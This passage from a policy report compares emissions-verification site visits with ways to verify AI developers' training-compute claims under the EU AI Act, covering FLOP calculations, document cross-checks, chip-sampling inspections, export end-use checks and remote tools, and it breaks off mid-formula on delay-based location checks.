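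A plant does not qualify if it has changed significantly since the last physical visit. The regulation's list of such changes includes new production processes and changes in the energy supply. The hired diesel generator from the earlier example would probably count as one, even if the operator had not updated its monitoring plan, but the verifier would have to know about the generator to apply the rule.

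The Commission says it allows virtual visits and waivers to reduce cost and administrative burden, and that the conditions on them keep verification reliable. It decided not to require an authority's approval for either, citing the "specificities" of the mechanism. One of these is probably that no EU authority supervises the plants. The verifier even assesses the monitoring plan, which the authority does in the EU ETS.

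This leaves much to the judgment of the verifier, which may save travel and effort by not visiting in person. After the verifier has decided, its report must explain in detail why it made a virtual visit or no visit, and the authorities that review importers' declarations can ask for its file.

The regulation is unclear about what happens when a plant changes verifier. Its preamble lets a verifier replace a physical visit with a virtual one only if that same verifier visited in person the previous year. The binding article requires only that "a verifier" made that visit. A new firm might therefore rely on its predecessor's visit, although it would still need to understand the plant well enough.

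The rules are looser for power plants that emit no greenhouse gases in normal operation, such as wind farms. The verifier can skip the visit if one took place in any of the five preceding reporting periods. The Commission reasons that these plants' monitoring plans would be "empty", so the verifier only has to confirm that the plant has no emissions.

In an emergency, the verifier can visit virtually under a test similar to the one in Article 34a. The verifier doesn't need approval and doesn't have to visit in person soon afterwards. The Commission's guidance gives Russia's war against Ukraine as an example. A Ukrainian steelworks could have virtual visits for several years in a row, including the first. If a physical visit is impossible and the plant doesn't meet the conditions for a virtual one, the verifier cannot verify the plant's report.

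### Does the type of site explain the rules?

One explanation for these differences is that virtual visits became routine for offices that hold data but remained exceptional for plants with meters. The European Commission gives a similar reason in a footnote to its 2026 guidance. The site of an airline, shipping company or fuel supplier can be an office, but the site of an industrial plant is always the plant itself, where reasonable assurance depends on "comparing the monitoring plan to the installation's physical reality".

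The explanation fits plants and airlines in both the EU and the UK, as well as ships. It only partly fits fuel suppliers. Their site is an office, but the rules don't allow routine virtual visits. Their verifiers can still often work remotely because many suppliers qualify for a waiver.

The EU's carbon border mechanism allows virtual visits in cases where the EU's own emissions trading system requires physical ones. In its guidance, the Commission requires verifiers to compare the monitoring plan with the plant, but lets them do this by video every second year. Suppose a steelworks in Poland and a similar one in Turkey make the same products. The Polish plant needs a physical visit every year because it burns several fuels and has process emissions. The Turkish plant may need one only every second year, although its equipment is no easier to inspect by video and its verifier may have to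 work through an interpreter. The difference in cost is a more plausible reason for the rule than any difference in what video can show.

The explanation also leaves out that lawmakers chose the location of the site. The Commission could have defined the ship as the site, since a ship has engines, fuel tanks and flow meters, much like a factory. Verifiers can usually stay on shore because they can compare the company's data with ship-tracking records and fuel purchases. An unlisted engine on board would normally draw fuel from the ship's own tanks, so the purchase records would still include its fuel, unlike the fuel used by the hired diesel generator.

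The availability of outside records therefore explains the rules better than the type of building does. Verifiers can check airlines against air traffic data, ships against ship-tracking data, and fuel suppliers against fuel tax records, but they have no equivalent for a steelworks, whether it is in Poland or Turkey. Under the border mechanism, the verifier instead has to rely on a physical visit from the year before and on the operator to report what has changed since.

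## What documents can show about a training compute claim

Outside companies keep some records of AI training, as outside parties do for flights and taxed fuel. Chip makers issue invoices, cloud companies bill by the hour and power companies meter electricity. But the developer decides which of these documents go into its file, and EU law does not require an independent verifier to check the developer's compute claim.

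### Who has to report training compute

The EU's AI Act contains the most explicit reporting duty. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers.

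The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describe the method. The notified figure may therefore be a forecast, made before any training logs exist to check it against.

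A developer that expects to stay below the threshold has to track its compute, but it notifies the Commission only if the total crosses the threshold. This developer has the most to gain from a low figure, and the Commission may never see that figure unless it asks.

Developers of smaller general-purpose models also have to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. (For models that generate language, images or video, the Commission treats 10²³ FLOP as a rough lower limit for counting as general-purpose.) The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, includes a standard form for this documentation. The form has entries for training compute, training time and energy used, so a reader can compare these figures with one another.

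The threshold dates from 2023, and many more models now exceed it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that developers may have the same duties for models they keep in-house. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies above 10²⁶ FLOP, so developers there need to calculate a similar total.

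### Whether the Commission can enter a data center

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request documents and information from developers. A developer that doesn't reply, or gives incomplete or misleading answers, risks a fine, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

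If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the Commission can request access to the model through software interfaces or other "technical means and tools", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* adds that this may include the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. An official with an employee's access could perhaps open the original training logs instead of relying on exported copies.

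Neither Article 92 nor the regulation's article on access mentions a right to enter a building. Access to "infrastructure" most naturally means a connection to the servers, and a developer may train a model in one data center and host it in another.

Another part of the Act does include a power to enter premises. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, allows AI Office staff to enter a company's premises in the EU, examine its books and data, question its staff and seal rooms. This power applies to certain AI systems, meaning products built on models, such as a chatbot from the company that developed the underlying model. The law's preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, treats oversight of the models themselves separately, under Article 88.

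The Commission therefore appears unable to enter a data center just to check a compute claim. An inspection of a chatbot could turn up records about the model behind it. The Omnibus allows such information to be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, but these include the duties on models, so the Commission might argue that it could use the records. Even then, the inspection power would not cover a data center in Texas, and probably not one in Sweden that the developer rents from another company.

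### Two ways to calculate the total

Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, gets within 30% of the reported figure. The European Commission describes two methods. One of them, the hardware method, multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed (H) and their utilisation (U), which is the share of that peak they achieved. Chips fall short of their peak partly because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

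Take a developer that trains a model on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that on average:

C = N × L × H × U = 20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The architecture method ignores the chips and counts the operations that the model needed. For many language models, the total is about 6 times the number of parameters (P), which are the adjustable numbers in the model, times the number of tokens (D), the words or word fragments it trained on. To process a token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. If the developer's model has 400 billion parameters and trained on 26 trillion tokens, the result is almost the same:

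C ≈ 6 × P × D = 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This shortcut works only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so a verifier who put the full parameter count into the formula would overstate the total.

The agreement between the two results may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Developers often calculate utilisation by measuring how many tokens the model processes per second, multiplying by 6P and dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. If the 40% came from that calculation, the hardware method repeats the architecture method in a different order. A verifier should ask how the developer measured utilisation. The chips' counters would provide a more independent figure, although they also count some operations that the Commission excludes, such as recalculating values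 to save memory.

Utilisation is often the least certain input. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a developer had reported that training its model took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, but the Commission had to assume the utilisation. The total is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP at 50% utilisation and would be about 4 × 10²³ at 30%.

Peak speed can also be a source of error. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers, and a chip like the H100 can do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A developer that trained in 8-bit but calculated its compute from the 16-bit peak, with the same utilisation percentage, would report about half the true total.

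### Which computation counts

A verifier can have every input right and still get the wrong total if the developer has left out computation that should be counted. The Commission generally includes all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities before release, so the main training run is only part of the total.

Synthetic data, which one AI model writes to train another, can add a good deal to training compute. If the data are not public, the developer must count the computation used to generate them, including the data it discarded. For example, a 400-billion-parameter model that writes 10 trillion tokens uses about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. If the developer keeps the best tenth, training a model of the same size on it takes only 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The training log would record the smaller amount, and the larger one might be in another team's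 records.

The developer can leave out safety testing, exploratory research, failed experiments with synthetic data, and the training of separate models that only score the main model's answers. These exclusions are reasonable, but they depend on what a job was for. Even when two jobs use the same chips for the same time, one may count towards the total and the other may not. The verifier may have little evidence of a job's purpose except the label an engineer gave it and the engineer's account of what happened to the results.

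### The documents behind each input

| Input | Documents from outsiders | Documents from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Chip sellers' invoices, cloud bills | Equipment register, scheduler log |
| Running time | Cloud bills, electricity bills | Scheduler log, training log |
| Peak speed | Chip maker's specifications | Training code, which shows the number format |
| Utilisation | None | Tokens per second in the training log, chip counters |
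| Parameters | None | Configuration files, model weights |
| Tokens | None | Training log, records of the data fed to the model |

The scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, logs which chips each job had and when. The training log records the run's progress, including how many tokens the model has processed.

Outsiders can document how much computing capacity the developer had, but not how the developer used it. Their records can still set an upper limit on training compute. One of the chips in the example could do at most 7.8 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, even if it ran at its peak rate throughout. A developer with 1,200 such chips could not have reached 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so invoices and cloud bills could confirm that it stayed below the threshold, if it had no other chips. For the developer with 20,000 chips, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, far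 above the threshold.

The parameter count is the easiest of the developer's records to check, because anyone with access to the weights can count them. The number of training tokens cannot be found this way, since longer training changes the values of the weights but not how many there are. For the token count, the verifier has to rely on the training log, perhaps with copies of the model saved during the run as further evidence.

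Documents from sellers and cloud companies are also less independent if they come through the developer, which could leave out or alter an invoice. The verifier should therefore ask the seller or cloud company to confirm the figures directly. Article 91 gives the Commission power over the developer but not over these companies. A cloud company may have its own interest in the result, for example if it has invested in the developer.

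### Errors that cross-checking catches

The simplest check is to redo the calculation from its four inputs, which is enough to catch a wrong exponent. If someone at the developer writes 6.2 × 10²⁴ instead of 6.2 × 10²⁵, the model appears to be under the EU threshold when its training compute is about six times the threshold.

A wrong utilisation figure takes a little more work to detect. Suppose the developer reports 25%, which would reduce the total to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its training log shows that the model processed 3.3 million tokens per second. Each token takes 2.4 × 10¹² operations (six for each of the 400 billion parameters), so the chips were doing about 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. Their combined peak is 2 × 10¹⁹, so utilisation was about 40%. The developer may have averaged in a week when the chips were idle, or it may have wanted a lower total, but in either case it has to correct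 or explain the figure.

A verifier can check the logs against electricity bills. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, 20,000 chips draw 28 megawatts and use about 60 gigawatt-hours in 90 days. A 60-day run would use about 40 gigawatt-hours. If the scheduler log shows only a 60-day run but the power company billed the site for 60 gigawatt-hours over 90 days, the verifier can ask what the chips did for the other 30 days.

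If a data center used more power than the reported training run needed, there may be a good explanation. Chips also use power when they serve customers or train another model, and the electricity bill looks much the same in each case. To check the explanation, the verifier would need the scheduler's records for the other jobs, and would again be relying on the developer's labels. Power use also varies with the weather and the workload, so a verifier is more likely to notice from the bill that a month of training was left out than that 5% of it was.

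As with fuel, it helps to trace records in both directions. The verifier looks for invoices for the 20,000 declared chips, then checks that every chip the developer bought or rented appears in the scheduler's records. An invoice for 5,000 chips that don't appear in any log would point to an omission.

### Chips that no document in the file mentions

Suppose the developer has 5,000 more of the same chips at a second site, which does not appear in its file. Another team uses them for 90 days, at the same 40% utilisation, to train an early copy of the model on a further 6.5 trillion tokens, mostly computer code. The developer then merges the copy's weights into the main model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the copy counts towards the main model's training compute.

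| | Declared site | Both sites |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Tokens | 26 trillion | 32.5 trillion |
| Electricity | 60 GWh | 76 GWh |
| Training compute | 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The true total is 25% higher than the claim, but the declared documents still agree with one another. The hardware and architecture methods agree because both leave out the second site. The training log matches the token count, the scheduler log matches the invoices, and the electricity bill matches the number of chips. Even access to the weights would not reveal the missing compute, since the merged model still has 400 billion parameters. As with the diesel generator that appeared in none of the plant's documents, checking the file more thoroughly would only make the verifier more confident in the wrong total.

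The developer need not be hiding anything. The person who compiled the claim may know only about the main run, or may think that a copy trained by another team counts as research. If a partner company provided the second site for free, the developer's accounts might not include an invoice for it.

The missing compute is 25% of the reported figure, so the error would also fall within the 30% margin that the Commission allows. A developer that knew about the second site could not honestly offer 6.2 × 10²⁵ as its best estimate. But if the Commission later arrived at 7.8 × 10²⁵, the difference alone would not prove that anyone had broken the rules. By comparison, an omission of more than 2% is material for a large plant in the EU ETS.

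The omission makes little legal difference for this model, because both totals are well above 10²⁵ FLOP and the same duties apply. Unlike a plant's operator, an AI developer gains mainly by staying under a threshold. A lower total could still help a developer contest its model's classification, because the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold.

Undeclared chips matter more when the declared total is close to the threshold. A developer with 3,000 declared chips, and the same speed, utilisation and running time, would calculate 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would not have to notify the Commission. If it also used 750 undeclared chips at a second site, the true total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would fall under the stricter rules, but the Commission would have no notification to check.

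Documents could still reveal the second site if the verifier knew to ask for them. The developer's payment records might show rent for a building or a large transfer to a cloud company, and a partner's bills might list the developer as the user. The Commission would need some reason to doubt a file whose figures are consistent before searching for these records. An employee could provide that reason, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has set up a whistleblower tool. An engineer who worked at the second site could report the site to the Office, which could then demand its logs.

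## What visiting a data center would add

In the EU ETS, verifiers visit plants to look for anything missing from the documents. A regulator could send inspectors to data centers for the same reason. The European Commission appears to have no right to enter a data center just to check a compute claim, so a visit would need the developer's consent or a new law.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors could examine: the chips' identifiers and activity logs, the site's total computing power, records of training runs, and signs of tampering. The paper is about treaties between countries, but its list resembles Article 21 of the AVR. An emissions verifier looks at meters, boundaries, data systems and staff. Each of these has a counterpart in a data center, though an inspector can learn much less from some of those counterparts.

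### Whether the chips exist

An inspector can pick a server from the developer's equipment register, go to its listed cabinet and check that it is there, with the stated number and type of chips. The type matters because an Nvidia H100 can do about three times as many 16-bit operations per second as the older A100. If the register lists 3,000 A100s but the cabinets hold 3,000 H100s, the developer's compute total is about a third of the true figure at the same utilisation, even though the chip count is right.

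Reading a chip's label is a weak test, because someone determined to cheat can get around basic serial numbers, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The inspector could instead run a short calculation on the chip and time it, which would expose an empty case or a slower chip. But the test interrupts the chip's work, and one stalled chip can delay a training run that uses thousands, so the developer would want the inspector to test between jobs.

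### How many chips to check

Checking all 20,000 chips in the earlier example would take weeks. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors look for a random sample of the chips on the list. Suppose a fraction f of the listed chips is missing. One random check finds its chip in place with probability 1 − f, and n checks all do so with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If the inspector wants a probability p of meeting at least one missing chip, (1 − f)ⁿ can be no larger than 1 − p. The number of checks needed is therefore:

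n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, the inspector needs 299 random checks if 1% of the listed chips are missing, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is just over 298. The inspector needs 59 checks if 5% are missing and 2,995 if only 0.1% are.

The length of the list hardly matters as long as the sample is a small part of it, so 299 checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 20,000. At five minutes each, the checks would take one inspector about 25 hours, or two inspectors about a day and a half.

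The formula assumes that the inspector picks each chip independently. Many servers hold eight chips, so an inspector might open 38 servers and count that as 304 checks. But if the developer has removed whole servers, these count as only 38 independent checks, and the chance of finding a 1% shortfall drops to 32%. The inspector should pick 299 servers instead.

### Chips that are not on the list

Checking a sample from the developer's list can reveal only listed chips that the developer does not have, but a developer that wants to stay below a threshold gains by leaving chips off the list.

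The previous section described a developer with 3,000 declared chips and 750 undeclared ones, whose true total was above the EU threshold. Suppose the 750 chips are in a separate room of the declared building instead of at a second site. An inspector who checks 59 of the listed chips, or all 3,000, will find every one in place. Since f is zero, no sample from the list, however large, can reveal the undeclared chips.

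Walking through the building works better because undeclared chips take up space and use power. At eight chips to a server and four servers to a cabinet, 750 chips fill about 24 cabinets. They draw roughly a megawatt, and the cooling system has to remove the resulting heat. An inspector who opens every door is unlikely to miss a room full of these cabinets.

The inspector can then sample in the other direction by picking chips in the building and looking for them on the list. In this example, 750 of the 3,750 chips in the building are unlisted, so f is 0.2 and 14 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one unlisted chip. But the inspector must be able to choose from every room. If the unlisted chips are in a room the guide keeps shut, all 14 chips will come from declared rooms and match the list.

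Missing chips can still be a useful clue. If 200 listed chips are not in their cabinets, they may be running at a site the developer has not declared.

### Rooms, power feeds and network links

An emissions verifier compares the site plan with the plant itself. In a data center, an inspector would compare the floor plan with the halls and follow the power cables from the grid connection to the servers.

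Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the power the declared chips should draw with the power the building uses. In the example, the 3,000 declared chips should draw 4.2 megawatts, but the building draws 5.25. They warn that the comparison is difficult if a building mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with ordinary servers. Even so, a 25% excess would probably be noticeable.

A verifier could make the same comparison from the electricity bills without a visit. A visit shows whether those bills cover all the electricity the building uses. There may be a second grid connection in another company's name, or an on-site gas turbine whose output doesn't appear on any electricity bill. The verifier's file on the plant with the hired diesel generator failed for much the same reason.

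Network links are less informative. Chips that train a model together usually need fast connections, so a thick bundle of fibre running into an undeclared room would be suspicious. But the absence of such a link proves little. In the earlier example, the team at the second site trained its own copy of the model and could have delivered the result on a storage drive. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, at ordinary internet speeds.

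Boundaries are also harder to check in shared buildings, as they are at plants where two companies share a site. A developer may rent two halls in a building with a dozen other tenants. If the inspector asks about a locked hall, the guide may say it belongs to someone else. The inspector can then ask the landlord for the tenant list, which they might not have thought to do before seeing the locked door.

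### Meters and logs

An inspector could test whether the scheduler log is complete by picking a server at random, having staff start a short job on it, and checking whether the log shows the job with the right number of chips and running time. Repeating this in every hall could expose a hall that uses a separate scheduler. Like watching a technician calibrate a gas meter, the test only shows how the system works that day.

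According to Ansari, the H100 chip already counts its operations, memory accesses and power use, but its designers meant these counters for debugging and did not build them to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Wasil and colleagues think data center inspections could detect unauthorised training runs only if the chips kept some form of activity log, and they list doctored logs as a way to defeat an inspection.

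Other equipment also records its use. The main electricity meter shows the total energy that has passed through it, and storage drives count the hours they have been switched on, like the generator's hour counter. Suppose a developer says in December that a hall opened in October, but the drives there show 5,000 hours, or about seven months. The drives may have come from another site, or the hall may have opened in May. The inspector can ask for the delivery records to help find out which. The inspector can't tell from the hours what the servers computed.

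### Interviews with staff

Technicians who repair servers know which halls have been busy. If the scheduler log shows a hall idle in March, but a technician remembers replacing failed parts there every week that month, the inspector has a discrepancy to investigate. Guards and cooling contractors may remember when a new room came into use.

People who work at a data center usually don't know what a job was for, which can determine whether the job counts towards training compute. The engineers who do know probably work in an office, perhaps in another country. An inspector would therefore need to visit the office too, as emissions verifiers sometimes visit a head office. Wasil and colleagues treat inspections of developers as a separate method and note that a developer could evade these inspections by moving work to a company not registered as an AI developer.

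In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include interviews and whistleblower programs among six largely independent ways to verify rules on AI. They consider both relatively simple, but say it is unclear how well they would work. Interviews depend on how well the people involved can lie, and whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Wasil and colleagues also see regular in-person interviews as a chance for employees to report something when their employer blocks other channels.

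### What an inspector cannot see

An inspector cannot tell by looking at a chip what it computed six months ago. If a training run ended in March and the inspector comes in September, the chips may by then be used to answer customers' questions. The inspector can confirm how many chips there are and how fast they run, but those figures give only an upper limit on training compute, like the one calculated from invoices in the previous section.

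A visit to one site also reveals little about work done at another. Baker and colleagues distinguish between undeclared work in known data centers and work in hidden ones. Visits help with the first problem but not the second, because inspectors need to know where a data center is to visit it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could reliably find secret data centers. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead, since fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced ones. A complete register of chips would give inspectors an outside record comparable to the air traffic data that verifiers use for airlines.

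Rented chips are even harder to find by visiting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes remote access through the cloud as "a path of least resistance" for organisations that cannot legally buy advanced chips. A developer could also rent chips to keep them out of its own buildings. Suppose it rents 750 chips for 90 days, and the cloud company then assigns them to another customer. An inspector would see no trace of them at the developer's data center. At the cloud company's site, the inspector would find the chips running the new customer's workloads. The best evidence would be the cloud company's billing records, which can be checked without a visit.

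### How researchers rate inspections

Ansari assesses 20 ways to govern AI hardware on a four-step scale from "speculative" to "currently deployable". Physical inspection is the only one of the six verification methods with the top rating. But it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously.

Scher and Thiergart also rate inspections as highly feasible, and think a programme to identify and count chips could start within a year. They assume political will comparable to the US response to the 11 September 2001 attacks, and have low confidence in most of their estimates. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, would instead combine special monitoring hardware in data centers with a shared data center that all parties have verified. Someone would still have to enter the buildings to install the hardware.

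These ratings cover whether inspectors could do the work, not how many false claims they would catch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that second question. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers and describes what audits at each level could miss. The dates and costs below are the paper's rough estimates from January 2026.

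| Level | Typical length | Access relevant to compute | Undisclosed training runs | When feasible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Company statements, some interviews | Missed | Already | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Compute allocation records, sample logs, wider interviews | Missed | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed compute accounts, authority to examine any system | Major ones found, if the accounts are adequate | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
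| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Short-notice inspections of facilities, tamper-evident logs, tests of hardware samples | Even fairly small ones found | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The dates for the two highest levels depended on large investments beginning soon. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sample are typical of the rest.

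Brundage and colleagues include short-notice inspections only at AAL-4, which they considered infeasible at the time, whereas Ansari rates inspections as deployable now. These assessments are compatible because AAL-4 combines visits with technology that still needs development, such as chips that can prove cryptographically which software they are running. A regulator could add visits to an AAL-2 audit without waiting for that technology. Visits might be especially useful there, because an auditor who relies on allocation records and sample logs is unlikely to find an unlisted room.

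### Lessons from nuclear inspections

A visit lasts a day while a report covers a year, a problem that nuclear inspectors partly address by checking facilities against their designs. Countries give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) design information for their nuclear facilities, and its inspectors compare the buildings with the designs during construction and after it. Data center inspectors could do the same while the halls are empty and the power cables are easy to follow. On later visits, they would mainly need to look for changes.

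Wasil and colleagues also describe the IAEA's seals, which carry unique identifiers and show whether someone has opened them. An inspector could seal an unused hall or a spare power connection. If the seal was still intact at the next visit, the inspector would have evidence that the hall or connection had stayed unused in the months between visits.

Arms control provides a precedent for limiting visits to a few specific tasks. New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed 18 inspections a year, in which inspectors counted items such as the warheads on a missile. Counting chips would be similar. But the two countries had agreed on which weapons to declare, whereas the purpose of a computing job may be disputed.

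### Physical checks on exported chips

Governments already send people to look for exported equipment. For example, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) conducts "end-use checks", in which an official visits a foreign buyer to confirm that the buyer is legitimate and is using the goods as declared.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years, covering many kinds of goods. Of these, 544 were favourable, and officials found signs of a violation in 38. They could not complete the other 94 (14%), for example because the buyer did not cooperate or they couldn't locate the business. The bureau tries to select risky shipments, so the share of checks with signs of a violation is not a rate for exports in general.

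The auditors also looked at the files for 157 checks. For 111 of them, BIS's central system lacked shipping records or other evidence from the visit. Staff later found more documents for 79 of these, but for seven they found nothing, not even the trip report. Supervisors sometimes gave a final rating without seeing the photographs or shipping papers that inspectors had collected. In the EU ETS, the independent reviewer should catch such gaps.

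BIS checks less than 1% of exported items each year. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald puts the total at about 1,500 checks a year and says that a single export control officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. He thinks BIS makes very few routine checks on AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025.

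Grunewald proposes that importers hire independent inspectors accredited by BIS. If inspectors visited larger sites more often, about 70 inspections a month per million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting within six months that a randomly chosen chip had been diverted. For a million chips, that is 840 inspections a year, more than half of BIS's current total for all goods.

Counting listed chips is the right test for export inspectors, because a smuggler claims to have chips that are no longer there. It would not catch a developer that understates its chips, since the unreported chips would not be on the list.

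### Trade secrets and security

Developers may object that inspectors could learn valuable secrets or create a security risk. A data center may hold a model's weights and customers' data, and even its size and layout can be commercially sensitive. Baker and colleagues accept that verification could expose sensitive information or concentrate power, and propose limiting verification to computing that uses thousands of advanced chips.

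Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers. They suggest that auditors work at the company's premises under controlled conditions, that only some of the team see the most sensitive material, and that auditors face penalties for leaks. They want auditors to draw a negative conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, much as an emissions verifier can refuse to approve a report for lack of evidence.

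An inspector can count chips and open doors without access to the developer's code or weights. The inspector could also report only whether the number of chips matched the declaration, without giving the number. The search for unlisted equipment, the most useful part of a visit, therefore reveals relatively little confidential information. Finding out what the chips computed is more intrusive because the inspector has to examine jobs, code or data.

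Security rules can still weaken an inspection. A data center may require visitors to have an escort and leave their devices outside, so the inspector would depend on the route the developer chooses and the instruments it provides. Both sides could instead agree in advance on a set of measuring devices, which the developer could examine before the visit. The inspector could choose which rooms to see on the day.

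### Cost

Grunewald estimates that the proposed inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. That works out at about $3,000 per inspection. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) considers on-site inspections effective but labour-intensive and costly, and would reserve them for high-risk exports.

The disagreement is partly about who pays. Inspections can be expensive for BIS, which has a small budget, but they are cheap compared with the equipment. At about $50,000 per chip, the price implied by Grunewald's figures, a developer with 3,000 chips would have spent $150 million on them. Even a thorough visit costing $100,000, far more than Grunewald's estimate, would be less than 0.1% of that.

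If developers paid their inspectors directly, they would create the same conflict of interest as in the EU ETS. Brundage and colleagues recommend urgent research on other ways to pay AI auditors. Trained inspectors may be harder to find than funding, because according to Avellar there is no accreditation system yet for independent export auditors.

### Staged premises

A recent smuggling case shows how a company might deceive inspectors. US prosecutors accuse people linked to the server maker Super Micro of diverting servers with Nvidia chips to China. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that the broker Ting-Wei Sun has pleaded guilty in the $2.5 billion scheme, while Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges.

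According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors allege that the group filled a warehouse in Southeast Asia with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working physical replicas, after sending the real ones to China. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes how Sun and another broker allegedly prepared for a Commerce Department check in December 2025 by loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, attaching them to the dummies and putting the dummies back in the manufacturer's boxes.

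One of the manufacturer's own compliance auditors allegedly never inspected the servers. KEYT, a California television station, reports that the auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the company under audit, while Sun supplied photographs and videos of the dummies. Requiring a visit does little good if the auditor doesn't make it, as the Gujarat experiment also suggested.

More careful inspectors could have exposed the dummies by opening a few boxes at random, connecting the servers and running a test program. In an operating data center, dummies would draw no power and produce no heat.

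A developer with undeclared chips might lock the room that holds them, put another company's name on the door or switch off the servers to lower the building's power use. Unannounced visits would leave less time to do this or to remove the chips, since moving two dozen cabinets out of a building is slow. The inspector would also need the right to have every room opened, including rooms the developer says belong to someone else.

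## When remote evidence could replace a data center visit

A visit covers a day or so, and some data centers are abroad or closed to outsiders. Researchers have proposed tools that check AI chips remotely, in some cases year-round. Each tool does only part of an inspector's job, and several work only after someone has installed them on site.

### Directed video and sealed cameras

On a directed video call, an employee carries a camera through the data center while the auditor decides where to go and what to open. The video shows the auditor cabinets, serial numbers and doors. Avellar considers such walkthroughs easier to stage than visits, though they take fewer resources, and warns that a company could use AI to generate the video feed. An auditor can make staging harder with unexpected requests, such as starting a test program on a server picked at random. The auditor still can't tell what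 is behind a door that the employee doesn't mention.

A fixed camera records one place continuously. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips at a site and then install security cameras, mainly to ensure that the declared chips stay there. A camera at the loading dock could also record new servers arriving. If the auditor seals the camera's case, tampering should leave a mark, but someone has to return to check the seal. The developer controls the building's electricity, so the auditor should treat a gap in the recording as a reason to visit.

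### Delay-based location checks

A location check measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a network of "landmark" servers in data centers around the world that would send these signals. GPS is less suitable because its signals are easier to fake and often can't get through a data center's walls.

If a signal travels at speed v and the answer arrives after time t, the chip can be no farther away than:

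d = v × t / 2

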